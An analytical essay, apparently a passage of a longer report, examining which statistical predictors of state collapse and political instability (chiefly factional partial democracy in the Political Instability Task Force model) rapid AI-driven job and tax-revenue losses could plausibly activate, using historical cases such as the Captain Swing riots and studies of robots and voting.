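# Which known predictors of state collapse could rapid AI-driven economic change activate?

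## State collapse, its predictors and the economic changes AI could bring

A state collapses when its central institutions lose effective authority. Government offices close or issue orders that nobody carries out, the police and army stop enforcing the law over much of the territory, and militias or local strongmen take their place. Collapse is the rarest and most severe form of political instability. Since the 1990s researchers have kept lists of state collapses, civil wars, coups and democratic breakdowns, and have tested which measurable conditions came before them. Candidate predictors include the type of regime, divisions within the elite, youth unemployment, falling incomes, strained public finances and the loyalty of the army.

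Several of those conditions are economic or have economic roots, so artificial intelligence could affect them. If AI systems took over a large share of paid work within a few years, wages, careers and tax receipts could all change at once. No country has gone through quite that kind of shock, so nobody can infer its political effects directly from history. It is easier to ask whether the shock would change the conditions that preceded earlier crises, and whether it would do so in the countries where those conditions matter.

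### What counts as a collapse

The working definitions come from the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), a CIA-funded group of academic researchers originally called the State Failure Task Force. According to SourceWatch's *Political Instability Task Force*, the group first studied extreme failures like those in Somalia and Zaire in the early 1990s, and later broadened its work to political instability in general.

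The wider category consists of civil war, mass killing by the state, and what the task force calls adverse regime change. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), the task force's main academic paper, counts a conflict as a civil war if it involves state forces and kills at least 1,000 people in all, at a rate of at least 100 a year. Mass killing means a sustained effort by the state or its agents to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group.

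Adverse regime change is the awkward category because it includes much besides state collapse. Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *State Failure Problem Set*, the task force's coding manual, identify most cases using the Polity index, which scores the institutions of every independent state from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). A country qualifies if its score falls by six points or more within three years, whether the change came by coup, decree or referendum. Other cases qualify because central authority broke down through revolution, a contested break-up or disintegration. A state counts as having disintegrated when its government can no longer provide essential services and reasonable security to at least half of the country, measured by population and territory. About a third of all adverse regime changes involve a complete or near-complete collapse of central authority.

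A change of government is none of these things. When a president loses an election and leaves, the winner takes over under rules that stay in force. Even a change of system may not count, since Goldstone and colleagues leave out peaceful transitions to democracy, such as those in Portugal after Salazar and Spain after Franco.

A coup is a method of taking power, and its coding depends on what follows. Officers who overthrow an elected government usually bring about an adverse regime change, often with too few deaths to count as a civil war, and they tend to take over a state that still works, as in Thailand in September 2006.

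A state can also survive a civil war. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* includes the United Kingdom for the conflict over Northern Ireland between 1971 and 1982, but the British state did not collapse. In a democratic reversal, the central government often grows stronger. The same list includes Turkey from 2014 to 2016, when President Erdoğan was concentrating personal authority. The task force therefore groups collapse and dictatorship under one heading, although they are nearly opposite failures.

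Somalia is a clear case of state collapse, which the task force's list dates from January 1991 to September 2012. The list also includes the Soviet Union, from August to December 1991, although its entry records no civil war. Marshall and colleagues treat the break-up of a state as a collapse if its rulers contest it, and as an ordinary exercise of authority if the state divides itself by its own legal instruments. The Soviet break-up counts as a collapse because Communist hard-liners in Moscow attempted a coup, and its failure led to the formal dissolution. Czechoslovakia negotiated its division in 1993 and therefore has no entry for that year. It appears on the list only for 1968–69, when hard-liners backed by Soviet troops crushed the Prague Spring.

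At the other end of the range, the list records an adverse regime change in France in June 1958 because the constitution of the Fifth Republic gave the president extraordinary powers over parliament. The French state nevertheless kept control of the country. The coding manual rates the weakening of state institutions on a separate four-step scale, from no significant weakening (1) to complete or near-total failure (4), and France seems to belong at 1. Marshall and colleagues concede that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They consider Polity scores reliable to within two points, and they reviewed by hand the cases within two points of the threshold, about 15 per cent of those they examined.

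Two broader terms also cover events short of collapse. A regime crisis is a serious threat to a country's system of rule, whether or not the state fails. An instability onset is the start of any of the task force's events in a previously stable country. Most of the statistical evidence concerns instability onsets. Goldstone and colleagues report results for all onsets, for civil wars and for adverse regime changes, but give no separate estimate for collapse, so their findings are only indirect evidence about it.

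### How rare these events are

Goldstone and colleagues studied every country with more than half a million people from 1955 to 2003. They found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), a base rate of 1.9 per cent. They merged events that overlapped or followed each other within five years, so a coup, the insurgency it provoked and the massacre that ended it would count as one episode. Half of the episodes (71) combined several events in this way. Of the rest, 44 were adverse regime changes alone, 25 were civil wars alone and one was a mass killing alone.

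Collapse is rarer still. The coding manual counts 136 adverse regime changes from 1955 to 2018, and a third of that is about 45 in 64 years, or fewer than one a year worldwide. This rough figure is on the high side because it includes revolutions such as Iran's, where a new regime soon governed the country. Only some of these cases were long periods of near-anarchy like Somalia's.

Events this rare are hard to predict. A forecast of "no onset" for every country in every year would have been right 98 per cent of the time but useless, because it would have missed every onset. The frequency of onsets also varied widely by region and period. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 of the 141 episodes, more than any other region. Worldwide, onsets fell from 35 in 1965–74 to 21 in 1995–2004, although the number of independent states had grown.

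### Predictor, cause and trigger

A driver notices one evening that the headlights are dim, and the next morning, after the first hard frost, the car won't start. The worn battery is the cause and the frost is the trigger, though the same frost had no effect on the neighbours' cars. The dim headlights were a good predictor of the failure, but fitting brighter bulbs would not have prevented it.

Political forecasting relies heavily on indicators that accompany instability without causing it. Infant mortality, for example, is one of the four variables in the task force's model, probably because it tracks poverty and weak administration rather than because infant deaths themselves bring down governments. An AI-driven shock might therefore change a predictor without changing the conditions behind it, which would alter the forecast but not the danger. Conversely, an indicator such as average income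 could keep rising while the conditions it used to reflect got worse.

The task force's list includes crises set off by sudden events. In Albania in 1997, pyramid investment schemes failed, and fighting and looting spread through the capital and the south. The government had already damaged itself by rigging an election the year before. In Haiti in January 2010, an earthquake brought down the central administration of what the task force calls "an already weak and divided regime". Many governments survive frauds and earthquakes. An AI shock could be a sudden event that sets off a crisis in a weak state, or a slower change that makes a state weaker. Only the slower change would show up in a country's predictors ahead of time.

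We count a predictor as activated by AI if evidence links it to state collapse, AI can change it within a few years, and the change occurs in countries that are vulnerable for other reasons.

The evidence has to show that a variable helps predict instability. Researchers have found many variables with a statistically significant link to civil conflict, but Goldstone and colleagues discarded those that did not help distinguish countries about to become unstable from the rest. This standard is demanding but sensible, and a plausible story about angry unemployed graduates doesn't meet it on its own.

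The condition about speed rules out some strong predictors. Having four or more neighbours with armed conflicts is a serious risk factor in the task force's model, but changes in demand for white-collar workers will not alter it soon. The condition also rules out anything that takes a generation to change, however much it matters in the long run.

A country's vulnerability matters because a shock multiplies the risk it already faces. Suppose a change triples the odds of an onset. In a country with a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the risk rises to about 0.6 per cent, which almost nobody would notice. In a country that starts at 10 per cent, it rises to 25 per cent. The same economic shock can therefore be disastrous in one country and have little political effect in another. Even a predictor that passes on all three counts only raises the probability of an onset, usually from a low level.

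### The shock to labour and the shock to public revenue

AI could reach these predictors by two main routes. The first is employment. When a firm finds that software can do part of its employees' work, it can redesign jobs, hire fewer people or dismiss staff. Only the last two reduce employment. The usual measure, AI exposure, is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks in an occupation. It covers all three responses, so it does not measure job losses alone.

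Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in October in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that roughly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, have some exposure to AI. She saw "so far [...] no apparent impact on the job market", but expected the nature of work to change faster from here on. These figures imply that average exposure outside the advanced economies is below 40 per cent, so the labour shock looks likely to hit rich and mostly stable countries hardest. That is a real difficulty for any argument that AI could lead to state collapse, but it doesn't refute the argument, because rich countries can become less stable and economic shocks can spread to other countries.

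By late 2026, there were signs that AI might be affecting hiring in the United States, though not layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations with high AI exposure. Workers in those occupations were not losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. How much of this is due to AI is disputed. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, call exposure an important but not dominant factor, since workers with less exposure accounted for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement but a growing employment gap for young workers.

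The layoffs many people expected did not come. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. This does not contradict Georgieva, because a change in who gets hired can go on for some time before it shows in total employment.

The other route is through the state's finances. Brookings' *Future tax policy* explains that if firms need less labour, the state collects less from taxes on wages just as more people need its support. The United States is a clear case, since about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*. Revenue can also fall short without job losses if national income shifts from wages to profits and the state taxes profits more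 lightly or less successfully. Such a shift was at least conceivable in 2026. American pre-tax corporate earnings had grown by 30 per cent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026), and The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reported Georgieva's warning that AI could shift the economy from labour towards capital.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed down for many years. It considers this highly unlikely because displaced workers find other work. This may well be right in the long run, but it is less reassuring over the two or three years in which a government with little credit runs out of money. In late 2026 the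 loss of revenue was still a forecast, with rather less evidence for it than for the slowdown in hiring.

Many economists are alarmed about AI's economic effects, even though little is visible in the data. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presented a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The risks they named included large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities included major gains in living standards. They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within two days, from Paul Krugman on the left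 to Niall Ferguson on the right.

Axios noted that the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, thinks AI does need steering, because he sees the industry's present course as a programme for pushing people out of meaningful work. The statement proves little about political risk, since it is worded in terms of "may" and "could" and does not mention political stability. It does show that well-informed people of different politics take the possibility of a very large and very fast shock seriously. Speed matters most here. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers and an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that societies had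 decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, and may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

### Three illustrative cases

Nobody knows how large the shock will be, so the three cases below assume different sizes. They are not forecasts, and they have no probabilities attached. Dynan and colleagues took a similar approach to American fiscal policy in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, published in World Commerce Review, using four scenarios, one of which has significant job losses.

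- The task-change case: AI alters what people do at work, and some occupations shrink while others grow, but total employment holds.
- The white-collar case: white-collar employment falls by a tenth in three years while output keeps growing.
- The recession case: the same white-collar jobs disappear over the same three years, and the economy is in recession as well.

The task-change case is closest to Georgieva's description of 2026. The white-collar case goes well beyond anything in the data so far. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall. Losing a tenth of white-collar jobs would mean about 3.2 million fewer jobs, or a little over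 a million a year, roughly five times the recent pace.

*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers. Briggs had earlier put that share at 15 million Americans over a decade, or 1.5 million a year. His figure includes people who go on to find other jobs, while the white-collar case is a net loss, so comparing the two understates how severe the white-collar case is. That case would still remove only about 2 per cent of all American jobs. Any large political effects would probably come from who loses their jobs rather than from how many people do.

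Of the two scenarios with job losses, the recession may be the more realistic. Briggs found that American firms have mostly automated during downturns. The share of workers in routine jobs held steady during expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each point that the national unemployment rate rose. Heavy white-collar job losses from AI during steady growth would therefore be historically unusual, although the United States has seen small white-collar losses during growth since 2023.

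The AI industry could also cause a recession. Georgieva notes that the share of investment-grade bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres, rose from under 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years, and that AI developers and their suppliers finance one another. In her severe scenario, a fall in AI share prices spreads through these debts and causes losses for investors around the world. A poor country with few office workers and little AI of its own could then suffer the downturn even if AI had not automated jobs there.

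All three cases are much milder than the transformation described in the July statement. They are also easiest to picture in the United States, where the data are best. In a low-income country, a tenth of white-collar jobs is a much smaller share of total employment, and firms may be slower to adopt AI, since advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure by the IMF's index. But a state with a narrow tax base may employ or depend on a large share of its few white-collar workers, so a small fall in total employment could be a larger loss for the government.

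## Regime type in the leading forecasting model

The leading model for forecasting political instability, which Goldstone and colleagues built for the Political Instability Task Force, uses four predictors: a country's type of regime, its infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state discrimination against minorities. They had expected to need many more, including rates of change and interactions between predictors, and were surprised that a longer list forecast no better. None of the four measures jobs, wages or tax revenue, which at face value is evidence against the idea that AI-driven job losses could bring down governments. The strength of that evidence depends on how they built the model.

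### How the task force built it

Onsets are rare, so the task force borrowed the case-control method from medicine. It compared countries that had an onset with similar countries that had not, and looked for what set the two groups apart. It could use 117 of the 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. The other 24 lacked reliable data from two years before onset, because they began too early in the period or in countries that were too new.

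For each onset, the researchers randomly selected three stable countries from the same region and year as controls, for a total of 351. For example, if an African country became unstable in 1969, they chose three others in sub-Saharan Africa that had no instability from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. They drew three separate sets of controls and got nearly the same accuracy with each.

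Matching keeps the analysis from becoming a comparison of Africa with Europe, but it also means the method can only show what sets a country apart from others in its region. Anything that affects every country in a region equally in the same year cancels out, because the unstable country and its controls share it. An AI shock that hit all of Latin America at once would barely show up in the results, even if it brought down many governments.

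Goldstone and colleagues then fitted a conditional logistic regression, which compares countries only within their matched groups. Each country gets a score, *s*, which is a weighted sum of its predictors. In a group of four with one onset, the estimated probability that the crisis falls on the country where it really happened is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄),

where s₁ is that country's score. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make these probabilities, multiplied together across all the groups, as large as possible.

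The scores only rank countries, so a forecaster must choose a threshold and predict an onset for every country above it. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more onsets. The task force chose the threshold that made the two error rates as nearly equal as possible, and the model then classified 80.3 per cent of onsets and 81.8 per cent of stable cases correctly. But onsets made up a quarter of this sample, compared with only about 2 per cent of all country-years, so in real use the same error rates would produce far more false alarms than correctly predicted onsets.

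### The four predictors

Regime type was by far the strongest predictor in the model. Most earlier studies had placed countries on a single scale from autocracy to democracy, but very different systems can get the same middling score. The task force looked separately at how openly people compete for the top office and how freely groups take part in politics, and sorted regimes into five categories.

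Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, have no real contest for power and suppress political participation. Full democracies combine free elections with open, well-established participation, and in 2010 the researchers put every member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in this category. Partial autocracies hold competitive elections but tightly control participation, as Singapore does, or allow participation but no real contest for the top office, as Jordan does. Partial democracies choose their leaders in competitive elections and do not effectively repress opponents, but either their elections are not fully free or participation is not fully open and well-established.

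The task force split this last group by factionalism, meaning polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs that pursue narrow interests at the national level. Its examples were Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before the coup of 2006. These are the estimates for all kinds of onset together:

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
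| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 17.8 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10.2 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 | 2.9 to 14.9 |
| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | Fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

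The interval for full democracy includes 1, so the data show no clear difference in risk between full democracies and full autocracies. Regimes between the two face higher risk. Some predictors matter for only one kind of crisis. Discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war but had no detectable link with adverse regime change, and the link between neighbouring wars and adverse regime change depended on which controls were used.

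### Reading the odds ratios

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent risk means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 36.9 multiplies the odds of an onset, rather than its probability, by 36.9. It raises a 1 per cent risk to 27 per cent and a 10 per cent risk to 80 per cent. To estimate a country's actual risk, the researchers had to refit the model and correct for the artificially high share of onsets in their sample.

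AI-driven economic change is unlikely to turn a full autocracy into a partial democracy with factionalism, so the more useful comparison is between partial democracies with and without factionalism. Their odds ratios relative to full autocracy are 36.9 and 6.2, which means the odds are about six times as high with factionalism. If a partial democracy with a yearly risk of 2 per cent became factional and nothing else changed, its risk would rise to about 11 per cent.

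The increase in risk would be larger for a full democracy. Under the model's rules, a country with free elections and factional politics counts as a factional partial democracy, so the multiplier is 36.9 divided by 2.7, or about 14. A yearly risk of 0.2 per cent would become 2.7 per cent, which is still low, but high for a country previously considered stable.

Both calculations treat a difference between countries as if it were the effect of a change within one country. The task force compared factional countries with other countries at the same moment, rather than following countries as they became factional. Factional countries may differ from the rest in ways that the other three predictors don't measure.

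The multipliers are also imprecise, and "several times the odds" is about as exact as the evidence allows. When Goldstone and colleagues refitted the model on a slightly smaller set of cases to compare it with a rival model, factionalism multiplied a partial democracy's odds by 4.6 instead of six. For civil wars alone, the multiplier dropped from nearly 11 to just over two.

For adverse regime changes alone, the odds ratio between factional partial democracies and full autocracies is 157, with an interval from 21 to 1,164. This estimate is based on only 49 onsets, and part of the difference probably follows from the definitions. Most adverse regime changes are counted because a country fell six points on the Polity scale, and a full autocracy near the bottom of the scale can't fall that far. This problem does not affect comparisons between partial democracies, which have further to fall.

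### What dropped out, and why that proves less than it seems to

Once the four variables were in the model, many of the usual economic explanations for unrest added nothing, including GDP growth, inflation, income inequality and the balance of payments. Neither did two measures of the youth bulge or the shares of adults who had completed secondary and post-secondary school. The paper also reports no significant effect for recession or public debt.

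The published list is only a selection, and it includes no measure of unemployment, tax revenue or the labour share. The closest measure to unemployment is the share of workers in agriculture. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about either of the main ways AI could affect politics.

Even variables on the list that failed the test could still play a causal role. Suppose a recession turns two rival parties into blocs that refuse to accept each other's victories, and two years later the army steps in. The coup would not have happened without the recession, but an analyst who already knows about the blocs gains little from knowing about the recession too. Because the task force tested growth alongside regime type, it tested only whether growth matters in ways other than through regime type. That is the right test for forecasting, but it does not establish whether an economic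 shock could start the process.

The model uses data from two years before an onset, so it misses a slump that begins six months before. With data from four years before instead, accuracy fell only to 75 per cent and the weights hardly changed. The four predictors therefore seem to describe lasting conditions, which help to show where a crisis is likely but not what will set it off.

A variable can also drop out of a model because it overlaps with another. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that civil wars depend on the state's ability to finance its forces and on conditions that favour rebels, such as rough terrain. Their model included average income, population, mountains, oil exports and ethnic divisions. Goldstone and colleagues tried these variables on their own cases and found that income was strongly linked to instability, with the odds of an onset about seven times as high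 at the 25th percentile of income as at the 75th. But income became insignificant when they added it to their own model.

In that comparison, the Fearon and Laitin variables correctly classified about 71 per cent of both onsets and stable cases, against about 82 per cent for the task force's four variables. The comparison somewhat favoured the task force, which had picked its predictors from a large field because they did well on these same cases, whereas Fearon and Laitin had designed theirs to explain civil wars. But this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the task force's model also did better on civil wars.

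A later model helps to explain what happened to income. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) studied 109 onsets of instability in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017, using every available country-year instead of a matched sample. They added predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved forecasts for years outside the training data, and stopped when adding another brought no reliable gain. The final model used only three predictors: regime type, infant mortality and years since the last instability.

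Baillie and colleagues found that GDP per capita was among the best single predictors in their data, but it added little once the model included infant mortality, because the two are correlated. They think infant mortality probably reflects something broader, how well people can meet their basic needs. Average income therefore drops out because infant mortality is a better indicator of hardship, but hardship still matters. Surprisingly, estimated risk rises with the third predictor, years of stability, perhaps because a country that has just been through one crisis lacks the people and resources for another.

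More recently, *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility* (Margalef, 2026) used machine learning to predict state failure a year ahead in 160 countries. It also found that political and institutional variables were the main predictors, while macroeconomic conditions contributed little. Its definition of failure may partly explain this result, because it is broader than the task force's and includes some cases of weak institutions combined with worsening public services. However, growth and inflation don't show who has lost work, so an AI shock could displace many people while both looked healthy.

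### Does factionalism already contain the violence?

Regime type is the model's strongest predictor and also its most disputed. In *The effect of political regime on civil war* (2008), the political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that the Polity handbook described factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mentioned civil war as an extreme form of it. A model that uses this code to predict civil war may therefore be partly using existing violence as a predictor. When Vreeland removed the affected components from the Polity index, the well-known link between civil war and regimes between democracy and autocracy disappeared.

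Goldstone and colleagues tested this objection by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. They reasoned that if the factionalism code merely reflected unrest, these measures should account for much of its effect. The odds ratios for regime type did not change significantly, and neither did the model's accuracy.

This is a good answer to the objection that factionalism is just another name for unrest, but it doesn't settle the matter. A general measure of violence can miss the particular violence that led a coder to call a country factional. Coders who score a country years later may also know what happened to it. Baillie and colleagues accept the task force's reply and note, on a related point, that a forecast is sound as long as the scores are fixed before anyone makes it. That condition is easier to meet when forecasting next year than when testing the model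 on a year like 1965, which may have been scored after the outcome was known.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A forecaster can use a code that includes early violence, because early violence is a real warning sign. Including it is a bigger problem for someone asking what AI might do. If AI-driven job losses made politics bitter but left it peaceful, the country would resemble only the milder cases behind the sixfold estimate, and its risk might rise by much less.

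### Which predictors AI could move

AI-driven economic change is unlikely to activate infant mortality as a predictor. Infant mortality usually changes slowly, and office workers losing their jobs would have little direct effect on it. A government that ran out of money might cut its health services, but the effect on predicted risk would probably be modest. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a 10 per cent rise in a country's infant mortality relative to the world average raises its odds of an onset by about 16 per cent. A yearly risk of 2 per cent would become 2.3 per cent. Because the measure is relative, the predicted risk would not change if infant mortality rose by the same proportion in every country.

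Neighbourhood conflict is no better a candidate for a predictor that AI could activate. AI might add to it late in a spreading regional crisis, but the crisis could not begin that way.

Discrimination is less clear-cut, since a government can change its policy in a month and might well reserve jobs for its own supporters if they became scarce. But the estimated effect of discrimination is the smallest of the four, and it appears only for civil wars. According to Baillie and colleagues, nobody has updated the discrimination data since 2009.

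That leaves regime type, and factionalism in particular, which can appear and fade within a few years. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (Marshall and Cole, 2023) reviews every case of factionalism in the Polity data between 1955 and 2018. The 184 episodes, in 106 countries, lasted about eight years on average, and nearly two-thirds led to an onset of instability. However, the paper counts a collapse of central authority as a continuation of factionalism, which makes it harder to separate the warning sign from the collapse itself.

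The size of the effect would depend heavily on the country. Baillie and colleagues estimated that the Central African Republic, a factional democracy in 2002, had a 30 per cent chance of an onset of instability within two years, compared with 3 per cent if it had been a partial democracy without factionalism. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, an autocracy with high infant mortality, the estimate was 10 per cent, and it would have been 31 per cent if the country had been a factional democracy. Both countries became unstable. Both were also poor, unlike the places where AI exposure is highest.

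The model's data provide almost no basis for forecasts about rich countries. Baillie and colleagues had no high-income factional democracies in their data, and they caution against strong claims about kinds of cases the data don't include. For a rich country, the multiplier of 14 for a full democracy that turns factional is therefore an extrapolation. Applying it means assuming that factionalism does as much damage in a country with a professional army, a large tax base and long-established courts as in one without them.

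The United States may be the first real test of the task force's model. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the Polity index, has coded American politics as factional since November 2016 and noted that the model then put the country at high risk. In January 2025 it recorded an adverse regime change there, an eight-point fall. The forecast's apparent success depends on the same organisation's coding of both the warning and the outcome, and others judge the outcome differently. The Pew Research Center reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit's index still classed the United States as a "flawed democracy" in 2025, with 7.65 points out of 10.

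Tracking any AI effect on this predictor is also difficult in practice, because Polity's public data series ends in 2018, before the current wave of AI. The American government stopped funding Polity in February 2020, and the Center for Systemic Peace has put general updates on hold.

The American case offers little evidence that lost jobs can make a country factional. In its history of the United States, the Center attributes the 2016 change to social media, a backlash against the first non-white president and Donald Trump's polarising campaign, but does not mention unemployment.

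## Factional politics and the effect of job displacement on it

Factionalism is the part of the task force's model that AI-driven job losses could most plausibly change within a few years, and it raises a partial democracy's odds of an onset about sixfold. The argument that AI could cause a crisis this way has four steps:

1. AI puts many people out of work or pushes them into worse jobs.
2. They blame their political opponents, or the political system itself.
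3. Parties take up the grievance and harden into blocs that will not compromise.
4. Elections, courts and parliaments stop containing the conflict between the blocs.

Each step depends on the one before, so moderate doubts about each step compound. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had occurred, the whole sequence would happen one time in sixteen. These odds are hypothetical, but they show why evidence for one step, such as a study linking robots to protest votes, only weakly supports the whole argument.

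The job losses had not happened by late 2026, so most of the evidence about what might follow comes from older machines.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

The best evidence that a labour-saving machine can cause violence comes from the Captain Swing riots in rural England. Between 1830 and 1832, farm workers and craftsmen set fires, looted, broke machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied how much the threshing machine contributed to the riots. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

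Caprettini and Voth searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for threshing machines and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one. That comparison could mislead if, for instance, farmers avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, so the researchers also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to labourers' mood. Those parishes also had fewer riots from 1830, though not before. That pattern is hard to explain unless the machines helped to cause the riots.

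How many riots threshing machines caused is much less certain. The simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots per recorded machine, and the soil method gives more than six. The larger figure would mean that the 600 or so recorded machines caused more riots than took place. There were probably several unrecorded machines for each recorded one, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes and newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them.

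The most useful finding for AI is that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for factory jobs. Caprettini and Voth call this suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on the smaller groups of parishes. If this is right, the danger depends less on how many people lose their jobs than on how quickly they find new ones. By 2026, people in the United States who lost their jobs were taking longer to find new ones.

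In 1834 winter unemployment in England was only about 2 percentage points higher where threshing machines had spread (7.6 per cent) than elsewhere (5.5 per cent). Losing a tenth of American white-collar jobs would also remove about 2 per cent of all jobs. The two shocks are otherwise very different, because threshing had been the labourers' main income for months of the year, the machines created no skilled jobs to replace it, and poor relief was already under strain.

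The state survived the riots. Army units suppressed them, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and a period of political reform followed. Most of the rioters had no vote, which left them few peaceful ways to object. Displaced workers in a modern democracy can object by voting.

### Robots and the radical-right vote in Europe

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied how robots affected individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It measured each person's exposure by combining the jobs they would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots at the time. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would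 look unaffected.

Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than voters at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. This is a large difference, given that average support was about 5 per cent. It remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. The more exposed voters were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

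This is fairly good evidence for the second step, that people whose jobs are at risk turn against the political establishment. National or regional indicators may miss this discontent, because automation creates winners and losers in the same town. Anelli and colleagues found clear signs of distress and discontent among individuals, but these disappeared in regional averages.

The study is much weaker evidence about factionalism. A party with 5 or 10 per cent of the vote may frighten its rivals, but it cannot split a country into hostile blocs on its own. Many of these parties compete in ordinary elections for years without anyone overthrowing the government.

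### Robots and the American election of 2016

The American two-party system turns small shifts in votes into large changes in power. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had decided the 2016 presidential election. They estimated how much exposure to robots grew between 2011 and 2015 in each of 722 local labour markets. For each industry, they multiplied its share of local jobs by its national increase in robots per thousand workers, and summed the results. A town full of car factories would score higher than a university town, whether or not any local firm had bought a robot. They then compared this growth in exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 across 3,108 counties.

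Their preferred estimate is that Trump gained 1.3 percentage points for each one-unit rise in exposure to robots. They based it on exposure predicted from each area's industries in 1980, which more recent local troubles could not have influenced. Exposure rose by 0.8 units in the average county, so robots would account for about one point of an average swing of 5.9 points. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had barely increased.

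That conclusion is fragile. Even with 95 per cent less growth in exposure, Clinton would have carried Pennsylvania by just 0.01 per cent of the vote. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives 0.5 points per unit instead of 1.3. At that rate only Michigan would have gone to Clinton, and Trump would still have won. Frey and colleagues also tried to predict exposure from robot adoption in Europe, but with the full set of controls this method was too imprecise to support either estimate. Robots very likely moved some votes towards Trump, but whether they moved enough to change the result is unknown.

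The Center for Systemic Peace has coded American politics as factional since November 2016, the month of the presidential election. If automation did decide that election, it helped bring about the event that marks the start of a factional period, though it changed few minds. The Center's own history doesn't mention job losses, and nobody can know how it would have coded the country after a narrow Clinton victory. The case does suggest that an economic shock could make politics factional without turning millions of people into extremists. In an evenly divided country, a shift of about one percentage point in the decisive states might be enough.

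### What AI has done to political attitudes so far

Robots mostly displaced men without degrees who worked in factories. Office workers are the most exposed to AI, and they have different incomes and political habits, so AI's effect on votes could easily be different too.

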